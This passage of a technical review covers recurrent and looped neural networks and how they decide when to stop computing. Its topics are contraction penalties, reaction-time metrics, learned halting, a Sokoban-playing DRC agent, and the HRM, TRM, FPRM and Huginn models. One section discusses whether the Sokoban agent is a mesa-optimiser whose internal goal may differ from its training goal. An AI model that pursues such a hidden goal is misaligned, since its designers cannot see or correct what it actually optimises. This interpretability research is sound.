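They instead added a penalty to the training loss. Let J be the matrix describing how a small change in each component of the state affects each component of the next state. The penalty grows when the sum of any column of J at the final state exceeds a limit λ, which they set to 0.9. This encourages the update to be a contraction near the final state without requiring it elsewhere. It can't guarantee a contraction, because large positive and negative entries can cancel. If a column contains 5 and −5,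 its sum is 0, but a change in that component of the state may grow fivefold with each iteration.

Adding the penalty to conventional training kept the overlap at 0.98 and reduced the average distance between the states at iterations 6 and 40 from 43.6 to 2.0. The combination of the penalty and recurrent back-propagation, which Linsley and colleagues call C-RBP, gave an overlap of 0.95 after 20 iterations with about half the memory. They could then train networks for 80 iterations, which was enough for curves of 20 and 25 dashes. Networks trained with the penalty on 14 dashes also did better on these longer curves than a network trained without it.

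The benefit on ordinary photographs was smaller. In a task of labelling every pixel, the feedforward model scored 39.4, and a recurrent version trained with C-RBP scored 41.6 after 20 iterations. With conventional training, the recurrent version scored 41.5 after only three iterations.

### Reaction time as accumulated uncertainty

Goetschalckx, Govindarajan and colleagues (2023), in *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models*, used C-RBP to train networks for 40 or 80 iterations, and measured reaction time without a stopping rule. Their readout estimates the evidence for each answer, and they use this to calculate an uncertainty after every iteration. The reaction time is the area under the uncertainty curve. If the uncertainty over four iterations is 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, the area is roughly the sum, 2.1. A harder image might give 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7,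 which sums to 3.4. Every image gets the same number of iterations. Because there is no threshold to fit to human data, any match with people is better evidence than a match obtained by fitting.

In one task, the network judged whether two dots lay on the same object. Its activity spread outwards from the dots until it filled the object, although training had rewarded only the yes-or-no answer. The network's reaction times were longer when the dots were further apart or in narrow parts of the object, as people's are. The correlation with human times was 0.31 for images where the answer was yes. It was also 0.31 when the network predicted which basket a ball would fall into after bouncing off planks, and 0.19 when it classified scenes as natural or man-made. At a correlation of 0.31, the network's times account for about 10% of the variation in human times between images.

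### Learned halting on longer curves

Veerabadran, Ravishankar and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels*, added the halting unit of adaptive computation time to recurrent convolutional networks. In their version of Pathfinder, the network must decide whether two discs mark the ends of the same curve. They trained on curves of 9, 14 and 18 segments and tested on 21 and 24. Their best network, LocRNN, typically halted after four to six iterations on the shortest curves and took up to nine on the longest. It was right 92.9% of the time with 21 segments and 85.8% with 24, compared with 50% for guessing. The limit in training was 12 iterations, so on this task the network handled longer curves without running past that limit.

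They did not compare these halting times with human data. The increase with curve length resembles human behaviour, but the loss of accuracy does not. According to Linsley and colleagues, longer curves make people slower but not less accurate.

LocRNN, trained on 9×9 and 15×15 mazes, solved 86.8% of mazes at 19×19 and 50.0% at 25×25. Veerabadran and colleagues also tried a convergence rule on a different network, stopping it when its state changed by less than a tenth of its first change. That network solved 50.3% and 21.4% of the mazes at those sizes, and did no better than guessing on the longer curves. The researchers point out that a network's output can be stable at the start simply because it labels every pixel as "not on the path". Because the two networks differ, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stopping rule. The rule did help on mazes, since the same network solved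 only 16.2% and 5.3% without it, when run for its training number of iterations.

### What a correlation with human times can show

More recent work confirms that network times and human times are related, but gives more reason to doubt that this requires a shared mechanism. In *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026) trained recurrent classifiers with a penalty on time used. The classifiers never stop early. They always run five iterations and combine the five answers with learned weights. "Time used" is the average iteration number under those weights, so it measures how much the network relies on later iterations. For example, weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 give a time of 3.

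Across 10,000 small photographs, the time the network used had a correlation of 0.299 with human reaction time, although the network was not trained on human data. Kriegeskorte also worked on the 2020 study, so this is not a fully independent confirmation. The human times were mostly between one and two seconds, partly because people had to find the right label on the screen and click it.

The correlation might exist because some images are hard for any system. A blurred photograph could slow down both a person and a network, even if they process it in completely different ways. Butkus and colleagues measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about the label, and controlling for this disagreement lowered the correlation only to 0.258. Among the 3,565 images on which everyone agreed, it was still 0.213. So disagreement explains little of the match, but images can be difficult in ways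 that don't cause disagreement. The researchers say their result does not establish a common mechanism.

*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) reports a similar relationship in a transformer that doesn't repeat its layers. People and the network were given three images and had to pick the one that showed a different object. For each trial, the researchers found the first of 24 layers at which the network's choice became correct and stayed correct. Human responses were about 31 milliseconds slower for each additional layer, so a network doesn't need recurrence to match human reaction times in this way.

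The correlation here was 0.796, but it can't be compared with 0.299, because Bonnen and colleagues first averaged the human times over groups of trials, which removes most of the variation between trials. After they controlled for the network's confidence, the correlation was 0.159, presumably across individual trials. They caution that the match may reflect the same trials being hard for both people and the network, since people solve this task with a series of eye movements, while the network processes each pair of images in a single pass. Computing their measure also requires the correct answer, so it couldn't serve as a stopping rule.

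A correlation can still help to choose between models, especially if they differ in only one respect, as Spoerer and colleagues' recurrent network and its counterpart with separate weights nearly did. Changing something that should affect one mechanism but not another is more informative. Goetschalckx and colleagues looked at junctions in mazes, which slow people down. Like people, their network took longer when the path between two points was longer, but the number of junctions along the path had no detectable effect. The researchers suggest that the network can explore many branches at once. Varying path length alone would not have revealed this difference, because a longer path takes more time whether a system follows one branch or all of them.

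## A Sokoban-playing agent given extra time before it moves

The networks discussed so far could finish computing before anyone used their answer. A game-playing agent has to choose a move at every step, and it may be unable to undo a bad early one. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target square. The player can't pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there, and a single push can make a level unsolvable.

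Suppose a box and its target are side by side at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target blocks the corridor, even though it looks like progress. The player has to push that box out of the way, put the far box on its target, and then return to the first, and thinking about this helps only before the first push.

### The agent and its two clocks

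Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, built an agent called DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM). Each of its recurrent layers keeps 32 output numbers and a memory of the same size for every square of the board, and updates them from that square and its neighbours. The main version has three layers with separate weights and runs the whole stack three times before each move. Every layer receives an encoding of the board at every iteration (input injection). Each layer also receives a summary of the whole board, so some information can travel faster than it would from neighbour to neighbour.

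The researchers trained the agent by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights so that moves leading to more reward become more likely. The agent had no simulator for trying out moves and no search procedure. After a billion game steps, it solved 99% of the test levels in the easiest set, compared with 96% for the best layered network. Each level had four boxes. The medium set contained only levels that a weaker DRC agent had failed ten times.

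The agent has two clocks. If h is its state and x the current board, one move takes three iterations:

h ← F(F(F(h, x), x), x)

The agent then moves, the board changes, and the next three iterations start from the network's state at the end of the last three, so work done before one move remains available for later ones. To give the agent more time, researchers override its chosen action and show it the same board again. Each of these forced thinking steps adds three iterations without changing the game.

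### What standing still is worth

Guez and colleagues gave the agent up to ten extra thinking steps at the start of medium-difficulty levels, and the share of levels solved rose by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, without the grid-shaped state, did not improve.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the agent on the easiest set and found where the gain levels off. Six thinking steps raised the share of medium levels solved by 4.7 percentage points, and beyond 16 steps it dropped slightly. Their breakdown for six steps shows that this gain is a net figure:

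| Result with six thinking steps | Share of levels |
|---|---|
| Newly solved | 6.87% |
| No longer solved | 2.23% |
| Solved both times, with a higher total reward | 18.98% |
| Solved both times, with the same total reward | 50.16% |
| Solved both times, with a lower total reward | 5.26% |
| Unsolved both times | 16.50% |

The agent therefore solved 81.3% of the levels, up from 76.6%. Choosing between zero and six steps for each level, with the outcomes known in advance, would raise this to 83.5%.

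The extra time seems to help mainly by preventing hasty pushes. On the newly solved levels, the agent without thinking steps put its first box on a target about four moves too early. Levels that needed more thinking steps also tended to have longer solutions.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect with 200 levels like the corridor example. Their DRC agent solved none of them when it had to move at once, and most of them after some thinking steps. Because the levels were designed to make hasty moves fail, the result shows what kind of mistake extra time prevents, but not how common that mistake is.

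### A plan in the state

An agent could benefit from extra time without having a plan. Bush and colleagues looked for a plan using linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's state. For each square, one probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. The probe's only input was 32 numbers from one layer's memory for that square. In the second layer, its F1 score, which is 1 when a classifier has no misses or false alarms, was between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four directions. A probe given only what was on the square scored at most 0.31.

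Over five thinking steps, or 15 iterations, these predictions became more accurate. Taufeeque and colleagues saw the same improvement, and the predicted routes also grew longer. Accuracy means how well the predictions matched what the agent went on to do, so it could rise even if the plan was bad. The higher solve rate is the evidence that the plans usually got better.

Probes can pick up information that the network never uses, so both groups also edited the state. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then added the probe's direction vectors to the state to favour the long route. Edits to the third layer made the agent walk the long way 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random vectors of similar size. For box-pushing routes, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. Similar edits let the agent solve corridor levels that it otherwise solved only with thinking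 time.

On standard hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues' edits redirected a box in 49.3% of attempts. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. The edits tended to fail when the push would have got a box stuck. When the editing stopped, the agent usually went back to a better route.

### How the plan grows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism from the weights. The agent's three layers have 96 channels, each holding one number per square. In 59 of them, the numbers mark out routes. For example, a high value on a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will later move right. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier moves cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%.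 The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, since erasing a random 37 of the route channels still cut the rate by 41.3%.

The routes form in stages:

1. The encoding of the board switches on a few squares next to boxes and targets.
2. Learned weights extend these beginnings, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and turn when they can't continue straight.
3. Walls and other obstacles put negative values into the route channels. The same weights carry these back along the route and erase it, so another route can form.
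4. Where two routes need different directions on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

In a level with two equally good routes, the network represented both in the first iteration and settled on one during the second move. After the researchers removed the weights between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

This explains fairly well why more iterations help. A route grows by only a few squares per iteration, much as information moved through the maze networks a few positions at a time. In the corridor level, the route from the far end has to reach the entrance before the agent makes its first push.

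### Walking in circles

Even when it isn't forced to wait, the agent sometimes walks in a small loop early in a level, returning to where it started without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing. Each move reduces the agent's reward, so training should remove pacing unless it brings a benefit. The researchers collected 13,702 loops on medium levels, most of which began within the first five moves, and tested whether the loops serve to give the agent extra computation.

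The plan was worse than usual when a loop began. On hard levels, the probe's F1 score was 51% at those moments, compared with 68% at the same point in other levels. It then rose by 0.96 points per move inside loops and 0.60 outside them. (A poor plan has more room to improve, so the second comparison is weaker than it looks.)

Six forced thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. In a better test, the researchers waited until the agent was about to walk a loop and instead gave it as many thinking steps as the loop would have taken. For at least 30 steps afterward, in at least 60% of cases, the agent made the same moves it had originally made after the loop, so the loop had done little except give the agent time.

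They also trained new agents with an extra action, standing still, that was penalized less than moving. The smaller the penalty, the larger the share of stalling these agents did by standing still, while the total amount of stalling stayed about the same. Some loops remained, and those may be accidental.

A layered network without recurrence also had a plan in its activations, but it computed that plan from scratch at every move. Waiting did not improve the plan, so the network could gain nothing from pacing.

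### The price of a wasted move

In the version that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, a move costs 0.1, putting a box on a target earns 1, removing it costs 1, and finishing the level earns a further 10. From these values we can work out when a wasted move pays for itself. Counting only the bonus for finishing, the move has to raise the probability of solving the level by

0.1 / 10 = 0.01

or one percentage point. But a failed level usually also lacks its last box, and it keeps costing 0.1 per move until the limit of 120. If the solution takes 30 moves, success is worth 10 + 1 + 9 = 20 more than failure, and half a point is enough.

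Training also discounts the future, so that each move of delay multiplies a later reward by 0.97. This changes the result a good deal. A bonus of 10 that is 30 moves away counts as 10 × 0.97³⁰, or about 4.0. One more move of delay takes 0.12 off that, in addition to the 0.1 penalty. The required rise, again counting only the bonus, is

(0.1 + 0.12) / (0.97 × 4.0) ≈ 0.057

or nearly six points. With the last box and the continuing penalties included, it is about four.

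Most of the loss from taking extra time therefore comes from the discount. Guez and colleagues list a penalty of only 0.01 per move with the same discount, which would lower the six points only to about three. The discount may also be why a smaller penalty for standing still did not lead to more stalling in total.

The agent gained 4.7 points on medium levels from six thinking steps, or about 0.8 points per step. That is well below the four needed to break even, so an agent that paced at the start of every level would probably lose training reward. Pacing can increase reward only on levels where the plan is unusually poor, and those are the levels where the agent paces. The average is a rough guide, since the first steps may help more than the later ones, and thinking can also shorten a solution.

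The training levels were also easier than the medium ones. An agent that already solves nearly every training level gains little from waiting, so it would learn to wait less than medium levels require. This is probably part of why forced thinking still helps an agent that can already pace.

Pacing is thus a stopping rule that nobody designed. The agent roughly keeps computing for as long as the expected gain exceeds the reward lost by delaying. The game's penalty and discount determine that loss, much as τ sets the penalty for extra computation in Graves's method. The agent has no halting unit and gets its extra computation by walking in loops. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to detect whether the agent was in a loop, but its F1 score was only 31%. The state may therefore contain no clear signal for "wait", and the agent may just loop while no route is strong enough to direct it.

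### When more time hurts

The 2.23% of levels that the agent lost with six thinking steps are cases of overthinking, at least judging by the outcome. The agent also solved one larger level with up to 16 thinking steps but failed it with 32 or more. Another level needed 128 steps, so no fixed number of steps solves both.

Extra time can also make the agent's solution worse even when it still solves the level. In one example, the agent without thinking steps pushed the boxes into place in an efficient order. With six thinking steps, it started with a different box and had to walk back for the others.

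Some of the agent's failures don't depend on thinking time. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the agent's output stage so that it could run on boards larger than those in training, then tested it on long zigzag corridors. It solved them up to 15×15 and failed on larger ones, however many thinking steps it had. In a level of normal size, the agent's moves fell into a limit cycle in which it kept putting one box on a target, removing it, and putting a second box there instead.

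### What extra time can't show about goals

This agent interests AI safety researchers because it may be a small example of a mesa-optimiser, a term Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. That goal may differ from the one its designers trained for.

Giving the agent extra time to think can't show us what its goal is. In ordinary levels, putting boxes on targets, finishing the level and collecting reward nearly always go together, so an agent with any of these goals would solve more levels after thinking for longer. To tell the goals apart, we would need levels where they require different moves, or a way to read the goal from the network.

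Taufeeque and colleagues tried the second approach in 2024 and found no sign that the agent assigned values to competing plans. They concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search in that sense. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues called the agent a mesa-optimiser and described the numbers in its route channels as a learned value function. The evidence is that targets raise these numbers, obstacles lower them, and the agent follows the route with the higher ones.

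Those numbers also differ from the training reward in that they don't reflect a route's length, whereas every move reduces the reward. The agent still tends to choose the shorter route, because that route connects box and target in fewer iterations and then suppresses the longer one. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. Whether such numbers amount to a goal depends on how strictly "goal" is defined. The preference for short routes, at least, comes from which route is completed first, though someone watching only the agent's moves could easily mistake it for a goal of saving steps.

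## Small recursive puzzle solvers: HRM and TRM

Unlike the Sokoban agent, a network that solves Sudoku puzzles can revise every part of its answer until it stops. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) built a small recurrent network (HRM) for such puzzles. HRM has 27 million weights, and they trained it from scratch on each task with only about 1,000 examples.

### Two modules and an outer cycle

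HRM has a fast module and a slow one, each a four-layer transformer with its own state. The fast module updates its state twice, using the input and the slow module's state. The slow module then updates once, using the result. The network runs this sequence twice, and then a readout turns the slow state into an answer. These six updates make up one outer cycle, and both states carry over into the next. At the usual limit of 16 outer cycles, the input has passed through 384 layers.

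Wang and colleagues wanted to stop the network from settling too early. Each time the slow module updates, it changes the conditions the fast module works under, so the fast state starts changing again. They took the idea from brain regions that operate at different speeds.

In training, they score the answer after every outer cycle and adjust the weights at once. The next cycle starts from the resulting state, but no gradient flows back into the earlier cycle. This is called deep supervision. Within a cycle, the gradient passes through only the last update of each module, which saves a lot of memory. The justification comes from deep equilibrium models and presumes that the state has reached a fixed point. For a state that is a single number, the exact rule is

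effect of a weight on the fixed point = effect of the weight on one update / (1 − a)

where a is the factor by which an update multiplies a small displacement. HRM's approximation leaves out the division. In the update h ← 0.5h + b, the fixed point is 2b, so raising b by 0.1 moves it by 0.2, and the approximation gives 0.1. With 0.99 in place of 0.5, the fixed point moves by 10 and the approximation still gives 0.1. The direction is right in both cases, but with many components it can be wrong too.

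### A halting unit trained by Q-learning

Q-learning is a reinforcement learning method that estimates the eventual reward of each available action. After outer cycle m, HRM's halting unit outputs two such estimates between 0 and 1, Q_halt(m) and Q_continue(m). Halting earns a reward of 1 if the current answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and continuing earns nothing by itself. Training pulls the two estimates towards these targets:

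target for halting = 1 if the answer after cycle m is correct, otherwise 0

target for continuing = the larger of Q_halt(m+1) and Q_continue(m+1)

At the maximum number of cycles, the second target is Q_halt(m+1). Suppose that, before this maximum, the current answer is wrong and the estimates after the next cycle are 0.6 for halting and 0.8 for continuing. Then the first target is 0 and the second is 0.8. The network halts once Q_halt exceeds Q_continue. In a random share of cases, training imposes a higher minimum number of cycles so that the network also explores longer runs.

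Graves's method penalizes computation through τ, but these targets include no such penalty. If an answer is right and will stay right, both targets are close to 1, so small errors in the estimates determine when the run ends.

The halting unit mostly saved training time. When it signaled a halt during training, a new puzzle replaced the current one. On hard Sudoku puzzles it halted after fewer than two cycles on average, but for the main results HRM ran all 16 cycles on every test puzzle. Wang and colleagues tested halting separately, on networks trained with 3.8 million Sudoku puzzles. With halting, the networks were about as accurate as with a fixed number of cycles and used far fewer cycles. A network trained with a limit of 8 cycles also became more accurate when the limit was raised to 16 at test time.

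### The scores in 2025 and now

With 1,000 training puzzles, HRM solved 55.0% of a very hard Sudoku set, on which a good conventional solver makes an average of 22 wrong guesses per puzzle. It also found the shortest route in 74.5% of 30×30 mazes. Three language models of the time, DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 and o3-mini-high, solved none of the Sudokus or mazes.

HRM drew the most attention for its results on ARC-AGI, a family of grid puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from two or three examples and apply it to a new grid. HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1 and 5.0% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, compared with 34.5% and 3.0% for o3-mini-high.

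Those comparisons are now out of date. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports a verified score of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for that language model. On ARC-AGI-3, a newer test that uses interactive environments, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports 62.7% under its standard conditions. Small recursive solvers have improved much less on these tests. The best one in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) scored 59.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 11.7% on ARC-AGI-2, though it solved 98.4% of the hard Sudoku puzzles.

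### Which parts of HRM mattered

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, evaluated HRM on hidden tasks in August 2025 and measured 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. It then changed the model one part at a time and reported the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. When it replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the transformer scored within about five percentage points of HRM without any tuning. The two scored the same with a single outer cycle. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of its lead with more outer cycles.

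The outer cycles mattered much more. Allowing two cycles in training instead of one raised accuracy by 13 points, and eight cycles doubled it. This gain could come from more computation on the test puzzle or from better weights learned by training with many cycles. To separate the two, ARC Prize trained a model with up to 16 cycles and then tested it with 1, 4, 8 and 16. With one cycle at test time, it beat a model trained with one cycle by more than 15 points. Further cycles at test time had a smaller effect, so a good part of the gain came from training.

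Training with learned halting gave accuracy a few percentage points higher than always training with 16 cycles. ARC Prize left open whether halting at test time could improve accuracy or would only save computation.

ARC-AGI may also be a poor test of whether longer runs help, because HRM infers much of each task's rule during training, before the first test cycle. HRM receives the test grid with an identifier for the task instead of the task's examples, and it has to learn during training what that identifier means. It therefore can't attempt a task that was absent from training. When ARC Prize trained it on only the examples from the evaluation tasks, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% for the full training set.

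### The Tiny Recursive Model

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) cited this ablation and simplified the design. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses one two-layer network for both jobs. Its state consists of the current answer, y, and intermediate work, z. In each round, the network updates z six times from the input, y and z, then updates y once from y and z. It runs this round three times per outer cycle, and gradients flow through all of the third round.

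That last choice came from an objection to HRM's gradient, which treats the state as settled after only four updates, without checking. Wang and colleagues had shown changes to the state shrinking in a longer example, but Jolicoeur-Martineau pointed out that even there they stayed well above zero. On the hard Sudoku set, TRM solved 56.5% with HRM's one-step gradient and 87.4% with gradients through the full round, the largest effect in the ablation. TRM solved 82.4% with two separate networks and 79.5% with four layers and fewer updates.

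The halting unit became simpler too. HRM's estimate for continuing needed a second run of the network at every training step, because its target depends on the next cycle. TRM drops that estimate and learns only the probability q that the current answer is right:

loss = error of the answer + cross-entropy between q and (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0)

Cross-entropy is a penalty that grows as q moves away from the true outcome. Training moves on to a new puzzle when q exceeds one half. Accuracy was 87.4% with this rule and 86.1% with HRM's, which Jolicoeur-Martineau did not consider a significant difference. *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (2026) notes that TRM also departs from Graves's method by outputting its last answer instead of a weighted blend.

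Like HRM, TRM ran all its cycles at test time and stopped early only during training. Without early stopping, the network trained for too long on the same puzzles and generalised much worse.

The 87.4% comes from a version without attention, which solved none of the mazes. The version with attention, which has 7 million weights, solved 74.7% of the Sudoku puzzles and 85.3% of the mazes, and scored 44.6% and 7.8% on the two ARC-AGI tests. The paper won first place in that year's paper awards (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Adding more updates to each cycle helped only up to a point, with Sudoku accuracy highest at 42 layers per cycle and down to 84.2% at 72.

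### Finding a solution and losing it

HRM's training presumes that the state stops changing once the answer is right. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tested this. On the hard Sudoku puzzles it held: once HRM had found a solution, later cycles left it alone. They then made very easy puzzles by taking completed grids and blanking a single row or a single cell. HRM kept the right answer on only about 75% of these. Often it had the solution after the first cycles and then overwrote it, and sometimes it never solved a grid with one empty cell. (Nothing in the design protects the given digits, so the network can change those as well.)

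Ren and Liu attribute the failures on easy puzzles to HRM rarely practising on nearly finished grids. All its training puzzles were very hard, and because gradients stop at the end of each cycle, every cycle in effect learned to solve a hard puzzle all at once. HRM's own partial solutions provided easier starting points only late in training. Consistent with this explanation, when Ren and Liu added a copy of each training puzzle with some of the blanks filled in, the failures on easy puzzles disappeared and accuracy on the hard set rose from 55.0% to 59.9%. In the mazes, HRM usually found the route early or not at all, and the main cause of failure was losing the route after finding it.

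Average curves can hide how individual puzzles get solved. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that HRM's mean number of wrong cells falls steadily over 16 cycles. Ren and Liu found a similarly smooth average, but on individual puzzles they saw the error drop quickly, stay flat for many cycles and then fall to zero almost at once. If a few more puzzles make this final drop at each cycle, the average falls smoothly even though hardly any single puzzle improves that way. A rule that stops when progress stalls would therefore cut off many runs before they succeed.

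### Fixed points that give wrong answers

During the flat stretch, HRM's state often stayed near an attractor that gave a wrong answer. Some runs eventually left it and reached the solution, while others never left. Other failed runs wandered or oscillated without settling.

A single number can behave this way too. The update

h ← 1.5h − 0.5h³

has fixed points at −1, 0 and 1. Starting from 0.1, the state reaches 0.998 after eight iterations. Starting from −0.1, it reaches −0.998. If the correct answer is "positive", the second run is wrong, yet its last steps are exactly as small as those of the first. Adding 0.5 to the settled state gives about −0.5, which returns to −1. Only a push past 0 changes the outcome.

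For one puzzle, Ren and Liu mapped a two-dimensional slice of HRM's state space and similarly found a correct attractor and a wrong one, with a clear boundary between them. HRM is therefore not path independent on such a puzzle. When it started nearer the correct attractor, it reached the solution within one or two cycles.

Ren and Liu also asked what made the wrong point attractive, and counted rule violations in the answers around it. Each repeat of a digit in a row, column or box adds 1 to the count, so a row with three 5s adds 2. Between the wrong attractor and the right one, the count rose slightly before it fell to zero, so the wrong answer had fewer violations than its immediate neighbours. They caution that it would be premature to say HRM minimises this count.

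Adding random noise to HRM's state mostly broke it, so the researchers varied the puzzle and the network instead. Swapping digits, for example writing 7 for every 3 and 3 for every 7, gives an equivalent puzzle that HRM processes differently. Versions of the network saved at different points in training also follow different trajectories. In each case they ran the network several times, discarded runs whose halting unit never signalled a halt, and took a majority vote among the rest.

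| Changes to HRM | Hard Sudoku puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 55.0% |
| Easier puzzles added to training | 59.9% |
| Ten saved versions of the network | 64.2% |
| Nine relabelled copies of each puzzle | 73.2% |
| Saved versions and relabelled copies | 85.4% |
| All three | 96.9% |

If nine attempts at a puzzle were independent and each succeeded 55% of the time, at least one would succeed 99.9% of the time. Relabelling improved accuracy far less than this, so either attempts at the same puzzle must tend to fail together, or some correct answers must be lost in the vote. On the mazes, using saved versions raised accuracy from 74.5% to 92.1%.

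Ren and Liu conclude that HRM's behavior is closer to guessing than to reasoning. They have good evidence that HRM can settle into wrong attractors and that restarts help, but their conclusion is less certain. Conventional Sudoku programs also guess and backtrack on hard puzzles, and one correct deduction can unlock the rest of the grid, so HRM could finish suddenly whether it was guessing or reasoning.

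### Halting when the state settles

Jolicoeur-Martineau had tried replacing TRM's updates with a fixed-point solver, found that it trained more slowly and generalised worse, and concluded that convergence was not essential. Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, got better results by designing the whole network around convergence. Their model, FPRM, repeats a single block without fast and slow modules. It has no halting unit and measures how far another update would move the state:

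r = largest change in any component / largest component of the updated state

The run ends when r falls below a tolerance, 0.1 in their comparison with TRM. Learned scaling factors keep the state from growing without bound and encourage contraction, but can't guarantee it, and on some inputs the state circles a fixed point. Movahedi and colleagues therefore damp the update:

h ← η · F(h, x) + (1 − η) · h

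This does not change the fixed points. With η = 0.5, the alternating example h ← −h + 2 becomes h ← 1 and reaches its fixed point in one iteration. FPRM lowers η whenever r has not improved for several iterations. Because r measures the undamped change, a small η cannot make an unsettled state look settled. But the procedure also stops when η becomes very small, so some runs end without converging.

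FPRM solved 94.2% of the hard Sudoku puzzles and 87.0% of the mazes with 7 million weights, and scored 47.5% and 6.2% on the two ARC-AGI tests. Its stopping rule also did better than a learned one. One task was to combine sequences of permutations of five objects, with up to 32 permutations in training and 128 in the test. A TRM with an extra layer suited to the task was right 91.4% of the time when it used its full compute budget, but 65.3% when its halting unit determined when to stop. FPRM was right 98.1% of the time and used more iterations on longer sequences. On a closely related task, the halting unit lowered TRM's accuracy by only one point, but few of the trained networks had learned to vary their computation at all. The savings from stopping early are theoretical, because Movahedi and colleagues recorded where each rule would have stopped while the rest of the batch kept running.

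A tolerance of 0.1 would stop the slow update h ← 0.99h + 0.02 long before its fixed point. On Sudoku the tolerance seems to work because FPRM's accuracy levels off at about the time its states settle, but whether a tolerance works depends on the network. Li and colleagues found that within five updates of solving a puzzle, TRM's state was changing by only 3% per update, but the change then rose to 10% and stayed there. After nine updates, TRM began to lose solutions. A tolerance of 5% might have stopped many runs in time, but a tolerance of 1% would probably have failed to stop most of them in time.

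FPRM does not have this problem. In the same study, its Sudoku accuracy rose from 90.1% after 3,744 layers to 91.6% after 24,960. But more than 8% of the puzzles were still unsolved, and if the model had settled on a wrong grid for any of them, r would be as low as for a solved puzzle. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) runs the same procedure with every state kept at length 1. This prevents runaway growth, but the model can still have wrong fixed points.

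### Stopping when the answer passes a check

A much better stopping rule for Sudoku is to check the grid with a short program after each cycle and stop when no row, column or box repeats a digit and the given digits are unchanged. This rule needs neither convergence nor a halting unit. The program has to check the given digits because HRM can change them and produce a legal grid that solves a different puzzle. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, so a grid that passes both checks is correct.

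With this rule, overthinking does no harm because the run ends at the first correct grid. A longer limit or another restart can only add solutions. Convergence is still useful for deciding when to restart. If the state has settled but the grid fails the check, the program should start a new run. Ren and Liu's halting units and majority vote serve roughly the same purpose without an exact check, so they can make mistakes that the check would not.

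For the mazes, a program can easily check that the marked cells join the start to the goal, but the task asks for the shortest route, and confirming that no shorter one exists generally means solving the maze by a conventional search. In ARC-AGI, the rule is unknown, so a program can't check the new grid against it. HRM and TRM instead solve up to 1,000 altered versions of each task and submit the most common answers, which fails when the model makes the same mistake on most versions.

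Deciding when to stop is even harder for open questions, such as requests for advice or a summary. A stopping rule can still measure whether the output has settled. *Looped Actor* (2026), for example, uses a version of FPRM that halts when successive output distributions barely differ. But a wrong answer can be just as steady as a right one. Training a halting unit like TRM's is also harder, because its loss requires a label for whether each training answer was right, and for many open questions nobody can supply that label reliably.

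## Huginn and Ouro: language models that repeat their layers

A language model with repeated layers can learn without hand-made labels, because it is trained to predict the next token and the text already contains the right answer. Huginn and Ouro, two looped transformers from 2025, learned this way from hundreds of billions of tokens or more.

### Huginn

Huginn has 3.5 billion weights in only eight layers. For a text x and r iterations, it computes

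e = P(x)

h(0) = random noise

h(t+1) = R(e, h(t))

next-token probabilities = C(h(r))

P has two opening layers, R has four layers that are repeated, and C has two closing layers. At the start of each iteration, a learned matrix combines the encoded text e with the current state, a step called input injection. With r iterations, the text passes through 2 + 4r + 2 layers, or 132 when r is 32.

The developers trained the model with a random number of iterations for each piece of text, according to *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Most of these numbers were below the average, but a few were much larger. The developers scored only the final prediction and backpropagated through only the last eight iterations, so long runs needed no extra memory. They started from a random state because they wanted the path independence that Anil and colleagues had described.

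The table shows Huginn's accuracy in percent on four multiple-choice tests. SciQ contains science questions. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, and in WinoGrande, it picks what an ambiguous word refers to. MMLU contains exam questions from 57 subjects.

| Iterations | SciQ | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.1 | 29.3 | 49.4 | 23.6 |
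| 4 | 80.0 | 43.5 | 55.2 | 23.4 |
| 8 | 92.1 | 58.5 | 55.6 | 25.3 |
| 16 | 93.9 | 64.7 | 57.8 | 31.3 |
| 32 | 93.5 | 65.2 | 59.4 | 31.4 |
| Guessing | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 |

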